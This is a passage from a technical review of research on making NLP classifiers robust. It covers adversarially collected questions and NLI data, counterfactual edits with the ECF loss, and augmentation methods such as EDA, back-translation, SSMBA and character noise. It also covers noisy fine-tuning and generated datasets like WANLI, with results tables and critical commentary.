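The questions that fooled BERT raised scores on adversarial tests by ten points but lowered them on the other datasets by more than four. Ordinary questions gave the best average on those datasets, but the random sample of questions written to fool the model, whether or not they succeeded, came close and kept the full gain on adversarial tests. Questions that fail to fool the model are therefore worth keeping. One of the twelve datasets, DROP, is adversarial, and there the random sample beat ordinary questions by six points.

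The bonus for fooling BERT probably explains the losses. BERT was good at questions about dates and people, so workers asked fewer of them. In the validation data, 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among those that fooled BERT. Selecting only questions that fooled BERT makes the training set even less like the questions a model will be given in use.

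### Many rounds of collection

A few rounds of data collection might not be enough. Once workers find a weakness, they can exploit it repeatedly, but if the model is retrained on their examples every day, they have to find another. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of NLI data. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages as premises and two labels. One group of workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed the check.

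The test consisted of about 1,000 examples that researchers wrote about the same passages without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool an updated model reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. People scored 93.2%.

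Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value, because accuracy with ordinary data soon stopped improving. They also found that hypotheses written against the updated model had more varied wording and more complex syntax than ordinary ones. Among those with high word overlap, 47% were entailments, compared with 54% in the ordinary data. These differences may explain why the method worked better over many rounds.

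The examples also helped a model the workers hadn't tried to fool. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the examples written to fool the updated RoBERTa. But on HANS and on MNLI's mismatched genres, RoBERTa did about equally well with all three kinds of data, and no better than it had before the first of the 20 rounds. The workers had covered the ten passages thoroughly, with some 700 training examples for each, but what RoBERTa learned from them didn't carry over to other texts.

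### Using the link between original and edit

Ordinary training treats an original and its edit as two unrelated examples, although the pair shows which words changed the label. Fan and colleagues' ECF algorithm uses this information by adding two penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

L = L_P + α · L_IRM + β · L_OCD

L_IRM treats the originals and the edits as two environments and rewards features that predict the label equally well in both. It multiplies the model's output f by a number w, set to 1, and penalises the slope of the average loss R in each environment:

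L_IRM = (dR_originals(w · f)/dw)² + (dR_edits(w · f)/dw)², at w = 1

If stronger predictions would reduce the loss on the original examples but increase it on the edited ones, the model is relying on something that works on only one of the two sets, and the penalty is positive.

L_OCD compares each original with its edit. It splits the vector h that represents a sentence into the part that affects the predicted label and the remainder h⊥, and penalises any difference between the two remainders:

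L_OCD = ‖h⊥ − h*⊥‖²

Here h* belongs to the edited sentence. An edit should change only what determines the label, so the rest should stay the same.

The table gives average accuracy on reviews from three other sources, or on MNLI for the NLI models. Automatic methods produced two of the sets of edits. One method is guided by a pre-trained model, and the other swaps words chosen by statistical matching.

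| Average accuracy on other sources (%) | Seeds only | With edits | With edits and ECF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment, human edits | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, human edits | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| BERT, NLI, human edits | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| RoBERTa, NLI, human edits | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| BERT, sentiment, model-guided edits | 85.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, model-guided edits | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
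| BERT, sentiment, word swaps | 85.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment, word swaps | 90.3 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

ECF helps in every row, by one to six points. Some of the gain seems to come from better handling of sentence structure. One review calls a film "predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained with edits classified it as negative, while the ECF version correctly classified it as positive. Workers who make minimal edits mostly change single words and leave structures like "predictable, but" alone.

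The theory doesn't fully explain this success. Within a pair, a genuine feature that wasn't edited looks just like a spurious one, because both stay the same while the label changes. Neither penalty can separate them, so part of ECF's gain may come from ordinary regularisation.

Fan and colleagues also report that edits generally beat the same amount of original data, including on NLI, which conflicts with the two earlier comparisons. For RoBERTa on MNLI, their score with edits (71.0%) is close to Joshi and He's (70.0%). But Joshi and He's RoBERTa reached 73.8% with ordinary pairs, higher than the 72.7% Fan and colleagues got with ECF. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but on NLI, collecting ordinary pairs would be simpler.

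### Can a language model make the edits?

If machine-made edits were good enough, cost would no longer be an objection. In Fan and colleagues' tests, however, RoBERTa did worse with either automatic method than when trained on the seeds alone, and ECF recovered only part of the drop. An edit that fails to reverse the sentiment is harmful because it adds a wrongly labeled example to the training set.

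One remedy is to let a language model change more of the text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment while making it keep some of the original's content. The resulting reviews are similar to the originals but have more varied wording than minimal edits. Training on them improved sentiment classification on text from the original source and from others, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. This fits the evidence that lack of variety limits minimal edits. But when more of the text changes, it is harder to tell from a pair which words mattered to the label.

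*People Make Better Edits* (2023) compared human edits with edits by language models for harmful-language detection, and found that the human edits were better. Current models write far better than those of 2023, so this may no longer hold. Joshi and He suggest having a language model propose varied edits to different parts of a sentence and having people label the results. People would then no longer have to think of new kinds of edit, but would still catch edits that don't change the label.

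## Do reworded or noisy copies still help a pre-trained model?

A crowdworker takes about five minutes to rewrite a film review so that its sentiment is reversed. A short program can copy the review almost instantly, making a few random changes and keeping the same label, and it works for nearly any classification task. Such copies helped the networks used before BERT, at least when labelled examples were scarce. BERT and its successors were already pre-trained on billions of words, so a few more synonyms or typos may help them much less.

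### Seven ways to copy a sentence

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, combined four simple edits under the name "easy data augmentation". For each copy, EDA picks one of the four at random. Synonym replacement exchanges words for synonyms from WordNet. Random insertion adds a synonym of one of the words at a random position. Random swap makes two words trade places, and random deletion drops each word with probability α. For the first three edits, the number of changes n grows with the length l of the sentence:

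n = αl

With α = 0.1, a 30-word sentence gets three changes.

In back-translation, one system translates a sentence into another language, such as German, and a second translates it back into English. Character noise imitates typing errors by changing random letters.

Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, introduced a method that damages a sentence and has a pre-trained model repair it. SSMBA picks a share of the tokens, masks 80% of them, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves the rest alone. A masked language model then draws a new token for each chosen position:

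x′ ~ q(x′ | x) and x̂ ~ r(x̂ | x′)

The random damage q turns the sentence x into something that isn't natural language, and the repair r should turn that into a different but plausible sentence close to x.

The table shows invented copies of the positive sentence "The film was slow but the ending was superb".

| Method | Copy |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The film was sluggish but the ending was superb |
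| Random insertion | The film was slow but the movie ending was superb |
| Random swap | The film was superb but the ending was slow |
| Random deletion | The film slow but the ending was superb |
| Back-translation | The film was slow, but the end was excellent |
| Character noise | The fjlm was slow but the endong was superb |
| SSMBA | The pace was slow but the ending was satisfying |

EDA doesn't check whether the old label still fits. The swapped copy is at best a doubtful positive. With α = 0.1, random deletion removes "superb" from a tenth of the copies it makes. SSMBA could just as well have ended the sentence with "predictable", so it has an option to relabel the copies with a model trained on the original data.

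Wei and Zou checked whether altering a sentence made its label wrong. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on unaltered examples and gave it nine altered copies of each test sentence. The network's vectors for the copies lay close to those for the originals, which they take as a sign that most labels were still correct. But this only shows that the network treats the copies like the originals. A network that ignores word order would place a sentence with swapped words right next to the original, even if the swap changed the correct label.

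*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) avoids deleting words because that can lose information. The method only inserts punctuation marks at random, so it keeps every word in its original order. It beat EDA on all five of the paper's text classification datasets.

### Gains before pre-training

EDA improved accuracy in models without pre-training. Wei and Zou tested it on five classification tasks with a recurrent network and a convolutional one, which detects short patterns of words. With 500 training examples, EDA raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.9%. With all the data, it raised accuracy only from 87.8% to 88.6%. Training on half the data with EDA gave 88.6%, slightly above the 88.3% that the best network reached with all the data and no EDA.

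Each of the four edits helped on its own when α was small. Deletion and swapping stopped helping or did harm when they changed too many words, while insertion, which keeps all the original words in order, was less sensitive to α.

Wei and Zou expected EDA to bring little benefit for BERT. They cite a 2019 study in which it made almost no difference to ULMFiT, an earlier pre-trained model.

### A test with equal tuning budgets

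Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested that expectation. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which is pre-trained to predict words in varying orders. Their six datasets cover film reviews (SST-2 and RT), subjective versus objective sentences (SUBJ), question types (TREC), sentence similarity (STS-B) and inference (MNLI). They drew at most 10,000 examples from each and set aside 2,000 for validation and testing. They then trained each model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or on all that remained (3,900 to 8,700, depending on the dataset).

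For back-translation, they translated each sentence into German, generated six English versions and kept the one that differed most from the original. They also improved EDA slightly by requiring each synonym to have the same part of speech as the word it replaced.

They compared EDA, back-translation and no augmentation for every combination of model, dataset and size, with the same tuning budget for each. They tried 30 random settings of the learning rate, dropout and number of epochs, with three seeds per setting. With augmentation, the search also covered the number of copies, from half to twice the number of originals. They then trained the best setting with 20 seeds, kept the ten runs with the highest validation accuracy and averaged their test scores.

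The table shows how much the better of the two methods changed average accuracy. The first two rows are from Wei and Zou, who tested only EDA and used a partly different set of tasks.

| Change in accuracy (points) | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
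| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

BERT gained a little at every size, RoBERTa gained essentially nothing, and XLNet gained only with 500 examples. Averages recomputed from the paper's scores for each dataset differ slightly (1.3 for BERT and −0.4 for RoBERTa with 500 examples) but show the same pattern.

Even these figures are biased towards augmentation, because picking the better of two methods gives it two chances to look good by luck and twice as many tuning runs as the baseline. Doubling the number of tuning runs for every method, with BERT on SST-2, changed augmentation's advantage by less than 0.2 points, so more tuning would probably not have made augmentation much more helpful.

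Much of BERT's gain comes from MNLI, where back-translation raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 66.5% with 2,000 training examples. Without MNLI, BERT's average gain is below one point at every training set size. RoBERTa's largest gain was 0.27 points, with 3,000 examples, and much of it also comes from MNLI. RoBERTa's MNLI baseline was unusually low at that size, slightly below its score with 2,000 examples.

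The paper describes its significance tests confusingly, but the figures seem to mean that augmentation helped significantly in 57% of the comparisons for BERT, 15% for XLNet and 13% for RoBERTa. In 28% of RoBERTa's comparisons, training without augmentation was significantly better.

### Does pre-training already supply the variety?

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model the same things as augmentation methods like synonym replacement and back-translation. These methods show a model that different wordings can carry the same label. A model pre-trained on enough text may already represent "slow" and "sluggish" similarly, so it can apply what it learns about one word to the other. If they are right, augmentation should help only when it supplies patterns that matter for the task and were missing from pre-training.

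Their main evidence is that BERT, which had the least pre-training, gained the most from augmentation. They also looked at film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only after augmentation, but that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews contained odd phrasing and rare words such as "wishy-washy". A hundred of them had 206 words that appeared in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random reviews. Augmentation and pre-training therefore seem to help with some of the same difficult texts.

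Three models are too few to settle the question, especially since they differ in more than the amount of pre-training. RoBERTa also had less room to improve on the easier tasks. With 500 SST-2 examples, it scored 90.8% without augmentation, compared with BERT's 84.3%. But lack of room can't explain the results on MNLI. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa scored 73.2%, ten points below its score with all the data, but both methods lowered its score by one or two points.

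The experiment measured only in-distribution accuracy, and a method that doesn't improve that could still help under a shift. Longpre and colleagues name out-of-domain generalisation as one possible use, but they expect a benefit only if the pre-training text contained little from the new domain. They cite their own earlier work, in which back-translation did not help question-answering models generalise to other sources.

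In a recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that simple methods such as EDA often harm large language models' performance on most tasks. They give no reference for this, but the likeliest source is BOSS, a benchmark they cite a little earlier for its evaluation of several robustness methods. Without a named experiment, readers can't tell which models and tasks the claim covers, so it adds nothing to Longpre and colleagues' results, which more often show little effect than harm.

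### SSMBA on text from other sources

Ng and colleagues tested robustness to distribution shift by training a separate model on each domain of a dataset, such as one MNLI genre or one Amazon product category, and testing it on all the domains. Their augmentation method, SSMBA, made five copies of every training example by masking some words and having RoBERTa fill them in.

"SSMBA: Self-Supervised Manifold Based Data Augmentation for Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness" reports average out-of-domain gains of 0.8 points on Amazon reviews and 1.8 points on MNLI. Only the MNLI result is for a pre-trained model. The Amazon gain came from recurrent and convolutional networks trained from scratch, so it doesn't conflict with the idea that pre-training makes augmentation unnecessary.

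The SSMBA experiments on natural language inference used RoBERTa, fine-tuned with five random seeds. They compared SSMBA with EDA, back-translation and a method in which BERT, fine-tuned on the task, replaces words with others that fit the label. Each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI was treated as a separate domain.

| Accuracy of RoBERTa (%) | MNLI, same genre | MNLI, other genres | Adversarial NLI, same round | Adversarial NLI, other rounds |
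|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.3 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 43.8 |
| EDA | 83.4 | 80.3 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Label-conditioned BERT | 84.2 | 80.3 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| Back-translation | 84.2 | 81.0 | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 85.7 | 82.4 | 48.5 | 43.8 |

EDA and back-translation helped RoBERTa on MNLI about as little as they did in Longpre and colleagues' test, even on genres it wasn't trained on. SSMBA helped more, but it mostly improved the model overall. The model gained 1.4 points on its training genre, and the gap between that genre and new ones shrank only from 3.7 to 3.3 points. On Adversarial NLI, SSMBA added six points on the round the model was trained on and nothing on the other rounds.

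SSMBA's success on MNLI is still hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the pre-training hypothesis. RoBERTa generated the copies it was then trained on, so they can't have contained language that its pre-training hadn't covered. The copies added the link between the new wordings and the task's labels. Pre-training on unlabelled text can't supply that link, although it should make it easier to learn.

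The result also differs from Yoo and Qi's finding that replacements from a masked language model made BERT worse at inference. They chose replacements that fooled the model and always kept the old label, whereas SSMBA draws replacements at random and can relabel the copies. Ng and colleagues tuned the share of damaged tokens and the labelling method for each dataset, which may explain part of SSMBA's lead if the rival methods were tuned less.

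Relabelling may matter more than the small changes in wording. In a separate test on reviews of baby clothing, the labelling model gave each copy probabilities instead of a single label. SSMBA worked best when it corrupted 45% of the tokens, but it still beat ordinary training at 95%. At that level, the copies are practically new texts, and the network mainly learns to imitate the labelling model. On natural language inference, heavy corruption pushed accuracy below the baseline.

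EDA's results on reviews are a further reason to doubt that pre-training alone explains why EDA fails to help. Averaged over four sets of reviews, EDA lowered the out-of-domain accuracy of two models without pre-training, from 66.2% to 63.6% for the recurrent network and from 67.6% to 65.7% for the convolutional one. Most of these tasks had 25,000 training examples and five possible ratings, so plentiful data and finer distinctions between labels may also make EDA useless or harmful.

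### Why a typo can do more damage than a missing word

Character noise has a different purpose from synonym replacement and back-translation. Users make typing errors, so a developer may want a model that tolerates them even if accuracy on clean text stays the same.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) explain in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* why typos are difficult for language models. Suppose "superb" is a single token and someone types "suoerb" instead. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has no entry for "suoerb" and may split it into "su", "oer" and "b", so the model receives three unrelated tokens. Deleting a word, by contrast, leaves the other tokens unchanged.

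Across five tokenizers, replacing 10% of the characters changed the token sequence six to ten times as much as removing 10% of the words. Part of this gap comes from how the paper sets the noise level, since replacing 10% of the characters affects far more than 10% of the words. A six-letter word, for example, stays intact only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. The difference per edit is smaller, with one replaced character altering 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one removed word altering 1.0 to 1.7.

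A model that reads single characters can cope better with noisy text than one that reads word pieces. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned four pre-trained networks in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then tested them on text with 10% of the characters replaced. The character-based network kept 70% of its clean-text score, while the three that use word pieces kept 49% to 55%.

### Does noise protect only against itself?

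Tao and colleagues trained BERT to give matching sentences similar vectors, and replaced half of the matching pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and its misspelled copy. With 10% of the characters replaced, the model kept 59% of its score on clean text, compared with 52% without the misspelled pairs. This training helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected just as well against typos and preserved the model's tolerance of missing words. The seven-point gain is smaller than the difference between the character-based network and the others, so the choice of tokenizer may matter more than that of training data.

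In generative models, by contrast, the protection was not specific to the noise used in training. Tao and colleagues trained a group of these models further on noisy text and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their next-token predictions for clean and noisy inputs. Whether the training text had wrong characters or missing words, the divergence fell from 0.30 to 0.17 under character noise and from 0.17 to 0.15 under word noise. But the comparison is with the original models, not with models given the same amount of further training on clean text, so some of the drop could come from the extra training itself.

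Smaller changes in predictions don't always mean more correct answers. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning in which some inputs contain character noise.

| Accuracy (%), ordinary → noisy fine-tuning | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AG News | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, SST-2 | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
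| Qwen2.5 7B, AG News | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SST-2 | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

Tao and colleagues write that accuracy on clean text hardly changed, but it fell by three or four points in two of the four cases. In those two cases, the noisy training helped only when 30% of the characters were wrong. At that level, only 12% of six-letter words have no errors, which is much worse than ordinary typing. The larger model gained clearly on SST-2 at every noise level shown, so the training can work, but a developer would have to test it on their own task.

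### Perturbed instructions for code models

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, studied models that write programs from English descriptions. They fine-tuned five models with one to seven billion parameters, one of them at two levels of numerical precision, on 30,000 pairs of instructions and solutions. They altered the English text in some versions of the training set, using nine methods. Three changed characters, three changed words (for example by inserting synonyms), and three changed whole sentences through back-translation or a different tense. They tested the models on 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic checks.

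They measure robustness by relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses on altered descriptions:

RD = (clean score − altered score) / clean score

| Average over the six model versions (%) | Solved, clean descriptions | Solved, altered descriptions | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
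| Fine-tuning on altered instructions | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on clean instructions. Altering the instructions raised the score on altered descriptions by half a point, which is less than one problem out of 161, and lowered the score on clean descriptions by a full point.

Relative degradation makes training on altered instructions look better than it was, because the measure also improves when the clean score falls. After ordinary fine-tuning, StarCoderBase-1B solved 21.3% of the clean problems and 17.9% of the altered ones. After training on altered instructions, it solved fewer of both, 20.2% and 17.7%, yet its relative degradation fell from 16.0% to 12.4%. Only CodeLlama gained clearly, from 25.4% to 29.3% on altered descriptions at full precision and from 31.3% to 33.0% at half precision. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model, fell from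 45.2% to 42.4%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of change helps with another.

| StarCoderBase-1B, problems solved (%) | Clean | Characters changed | Words changed | Sentences changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Trained on changed characters | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Trained on changed words | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
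| Trained on changed sentences | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Trained on all three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on changed characters helped a little against changed characters but hurt performance everywhere else, and training on changed words didn't help even against changed words. The mixture was the only altered set that matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three kinds of altered description. Combined training similarly protected Tamber and colleagues' reranker against several attacks. But the mixture's largest gain for this model is 2.3 points, and the results for the other models suggest such gains don't always carry over.

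Liu and colleagues found the best balance between scores on clean and altered instructions when they altered 50% to 70% of the training instructions, but the results did not improve steadily as that proportion rose.

### What noisy inputs cost on clean text

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of three kinds of error, each in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. Typing errors affect about a tenth of the words in an altered input, and grammatical errors about 15%. The third kind pairs an unchanged input with a wrong answer. All the tests use clean text, so they measure how much the noise harms a model, not whether it makes the model more robust.

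| Sentiment accuracy on clean text (%) | Clean training | 40% with typos | 40% with grammatical errors | 40% with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 85.1 |

Typos and grammatical errors lower these models' scores by at most half a point, while wrong labels lower them by 9 to 37 points. A copy with a few misspellings is therefore much less risky to train on than one whose label no longer fits.

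The paper also suggests that typos can improve a model, but the evidence is weak. Its most striking case is GPT-2 on question answering, where the score rose from 35.5 with clean training to 44.0 with typos in 40% of the examples. With typos in 30%, the score was 34.9. A nine-point jump between neighbouring noise levels looks more like chance variation in one training run than a benefit of typos.

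## When does enlarging the training set with new examples help?

New examples can add information that reworded copies of the original examples cannot, whether they come from the same source as the training set, come from datasets for related tasks, or are generated by a language model. Their content matters more than their number. If the same shortcuts work on both the new and the original examples, training on both is unlikely to stop the model from relying on those shortcuts.

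### More examples from the same source

Suppose someone doubles the size of MNLI by paying more crowdworkers to follow the same instructions. The new workers will probably write examples with the same patterns, so the rule "word overlap means entailment" will stay as accurate as before, and a model will gain just as much by relying on it.

The larger set does contain more exceptions to the rule, though, and pre-trained models can learn from surprisingly few. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found 727 MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail it. (This count includes neutral pairs and is higher than McCoy and colleagues' 261.) They removed more and more of the non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap, and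 retrained the models each time. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and most pre-trained models were close to chance once 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, had been removed. Removing as many random pairs did not have this effect. Since 25,000 is far more than 727, the models apparently also learn from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

Pre-training seems to help a model generalise from exceptions, but the model still needs exceptions in its training data. A BERT network with no pre-training scored 49.9% on HANS after training on the full MNLI set, which includes exceptions. Pre-trained BERT scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%.

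These scores also depended on long training. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS, where McCoy and colleagues' BERT had scored 53.8%, kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore end training before the model has learned the exceptions. Training for longer takes little effort, so it is worth trying before collecting more data.

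Some exceptions take many more examples to learn than others. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, they all quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, the models reached only about 90%, even with all 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer (21 words on average, compared with 9 in HANS) and have more complex syntax. The Quora question pairs contain only 247 exceptions of the PAWS kind, which may be why pre-training hardly improved PAWS scores.

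Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore a slow way to weaken a known shortcut. At MNLI's rate, getting 1,000 more exceptions with complete overlap would require about 540,000 more pairs, whereas Min and colleagues made 405 useful exceptions with a simple program. Ordinary examples are a better choice against shifts that nobody has identified, since they worked as well on MNLI as the same number of counterfactual edits.

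### Data from related tasks

Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning, fine-tuning one pre-trained network on several datasets at once. Each dataset has its own final classification layer, so their labels don't have to match. To improve a model for MNLI, they added SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS. To improve a model for Quora, they added MNLI, SNLI and HANS.

| Accuracy (%), target data alone → with related data | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
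|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 → 83.7 | 87.4 → 86.4 |
| HANS, model for MNLI | 62.5 → 68.2 | 74.1 → 72.8 |
| Quora | 90.8 → 91.3 | 91.5 → 91.7 |
| PAWS with Quora questions, model for Quora | 36.1 → 45.9 | 42.6 → 51.7 |
| PAWS with Wikipedia sentences, model for Quora | 46.9 → 52.0 | 49.6 → 57.7 |

The related data helped both models on PAWS, but on HANS it helped only BERT. RoBERTa may already have learned what it could from MNLI's exceptions. Even the improved scores on the Quora version of PAWS are well below the 70% or so that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

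BERT's improvement on PAWS depended far more on the exceptions in the Quora data than on HANS, although HANS also penalizes a model for ignoring word order. Leaving HANS out lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points. Removing 228 of these exceptions from the 364,000 Quora pairs cut the score from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random Quora pairs left it at 44.3%. The score was also 44.3% when Tu and colleagues instead removed the 727 exceptions from MNLI. The related data apparently made it easier for BERT to learn from the few exceptions in its target dataset, and helped little without them.

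The results on HANS fit this account. With related data, BERT's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on the pairs that test general word overlap, but by less than three points on those that test the two narrower patterns. Of MNLI's 727 exceptions, 85% follow the general pattern.

### How a language model can write the missing examples

If a dataset has too few exceptions, a language model can write more. Someone has to choose seed examples for it to imitate, put them in a prompt, label the new examples, filter out the bad ones and mix the rest with the original data. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) produced 107,885 NLI pairs in roughly this way, using GPT-3 to write the examples and crowdworkers to judge them.

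Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI, saving a copy of the model after each epoch. For most pairs, the model's confidence in the correct label soon becomes high and stays there, but for some, which they call ambiguous, it fluctuates between epochs. Earlier work had found that ambiguous pairs contain fewer spurious correlations and that training on them produces more robust models. Liu and colleagues therefore took their seeds from the most ambiguous quarter of MNLI, which they could do without first identifying any specific shortcut.

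For each seed, they found the four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. These neighbours often require similar reasoning even when their topics differ. They then gave GPT-3 all five pairs in a prompt and asked for more of the same kind. In one seed, the premise gives each part a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis gives it a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 generated a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied.

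GPT-3 wrote five pairs per prompt. After discarding obvious failures, such as copies of the pairs in the prompt, Liu and colleagues scored each remaining pair x with the saved copies of RoBERTa:

σ(x) = max over labels y of SD over epochs e of pₑ(y | x)

Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the copy from epoch e gives to label y, and SD is the standard deviation. If the probability of entailment is 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 over five epochs, its standard deviation is 0.26. If it climbs from 0.95 to 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.01, and the model would learn little from the pair. They kept half of the generated pairs, taking the highest-scoring ones in equal numbers for each intended label.

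Two crowdworkers then read each pair. They could discard it or correct its wording, and they chose the label. A third of the pairs were meant to be contradictions, but workers gave that label to only 15% of all pairs. Without their labels, probably at least about half of the intended contradictions would have entered the training set mislabeled. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has difficulty imitating contradictions because it was trained on mostly coherent text.

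Workers changed the wording of only 3.5% of the pairs. In pilot studies, workers with more freedom to rewrite had reintroduced patterns familiar from crowdsourced data. When two workers chose different labels for an unchanged pair, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. Many of these disagreements concern real ambiguities, such as whether a crime rate that fell by "almost half" has fallen by half.

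### A smaller training set that works better

The resulting training set has 103,000 pairs, about a quarter as many as MNLI. The table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on different combinations of training data. The diagnostics come from GLUE. FEVER-NLI tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a claim, and the BIG-Bench set combines four small entailment tests.

| Training data | Pairs | Diagnostics | HANS | Adversarial NLI | FEVER-NLI | BIG-Bench |
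|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 68.5 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| MNLI, SNLI and Adversarial NLI | 943,000 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 54.2 (not a shift) | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| MNLI, partly replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 71.0 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 36.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 70.1 | 85.2 |

A larger training set alone did little to improve accuracy on HANS. Adding SNLI and Adversarial NLI more than doubled the training set but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while replacing MNLI with WANLI raised it by 11 points. Training on WANLI also beat training on MNLI on the three test sets not shown in the table.

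Training on MNLI and WANLI together worked less well than training on WANLI alone on seven of the eight outside tests, all but FEVER-NLI. Liu and colleagues think MNLI's many easy pairs dilute the useful ones. A generated set can therefore replace the original training set instead of being added to it, if it is large and people have checked it.

It's harder to say which part of the pipeline produced the improvement, because Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to build further datasets with other seeds, other prompts or no filter. Selection may matter, since Zhang and Pavlick's unselected generated pairs had no consistent effect on HANS. But nobody checked the labels on those pairs either, so the comparison can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of human checking.

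WANLI also has shortcuts. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 41.6% accuracy on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MNLI and 33% for guessing. The lower score is an improvement, but a classifier that saw only WANLI's premises reached 42.9%. In MNLI, the premise alone doesn't help predict the label, because each premise appears with all three labels. Some of WANLI's other clues make no obvious sense, such as links between a label and the words "second" or "was".

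*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts by finding shortcuts, searching the training data for the two-word phrases that best predict a label. A language model then edits premises so that hypotheses containing the same phrase get a different label, and several other language models check the results. This targets exceptions to a shortcut more directly than WANLI does, but only for shortcuts that appear as phrases.

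### Generated passages for question answering

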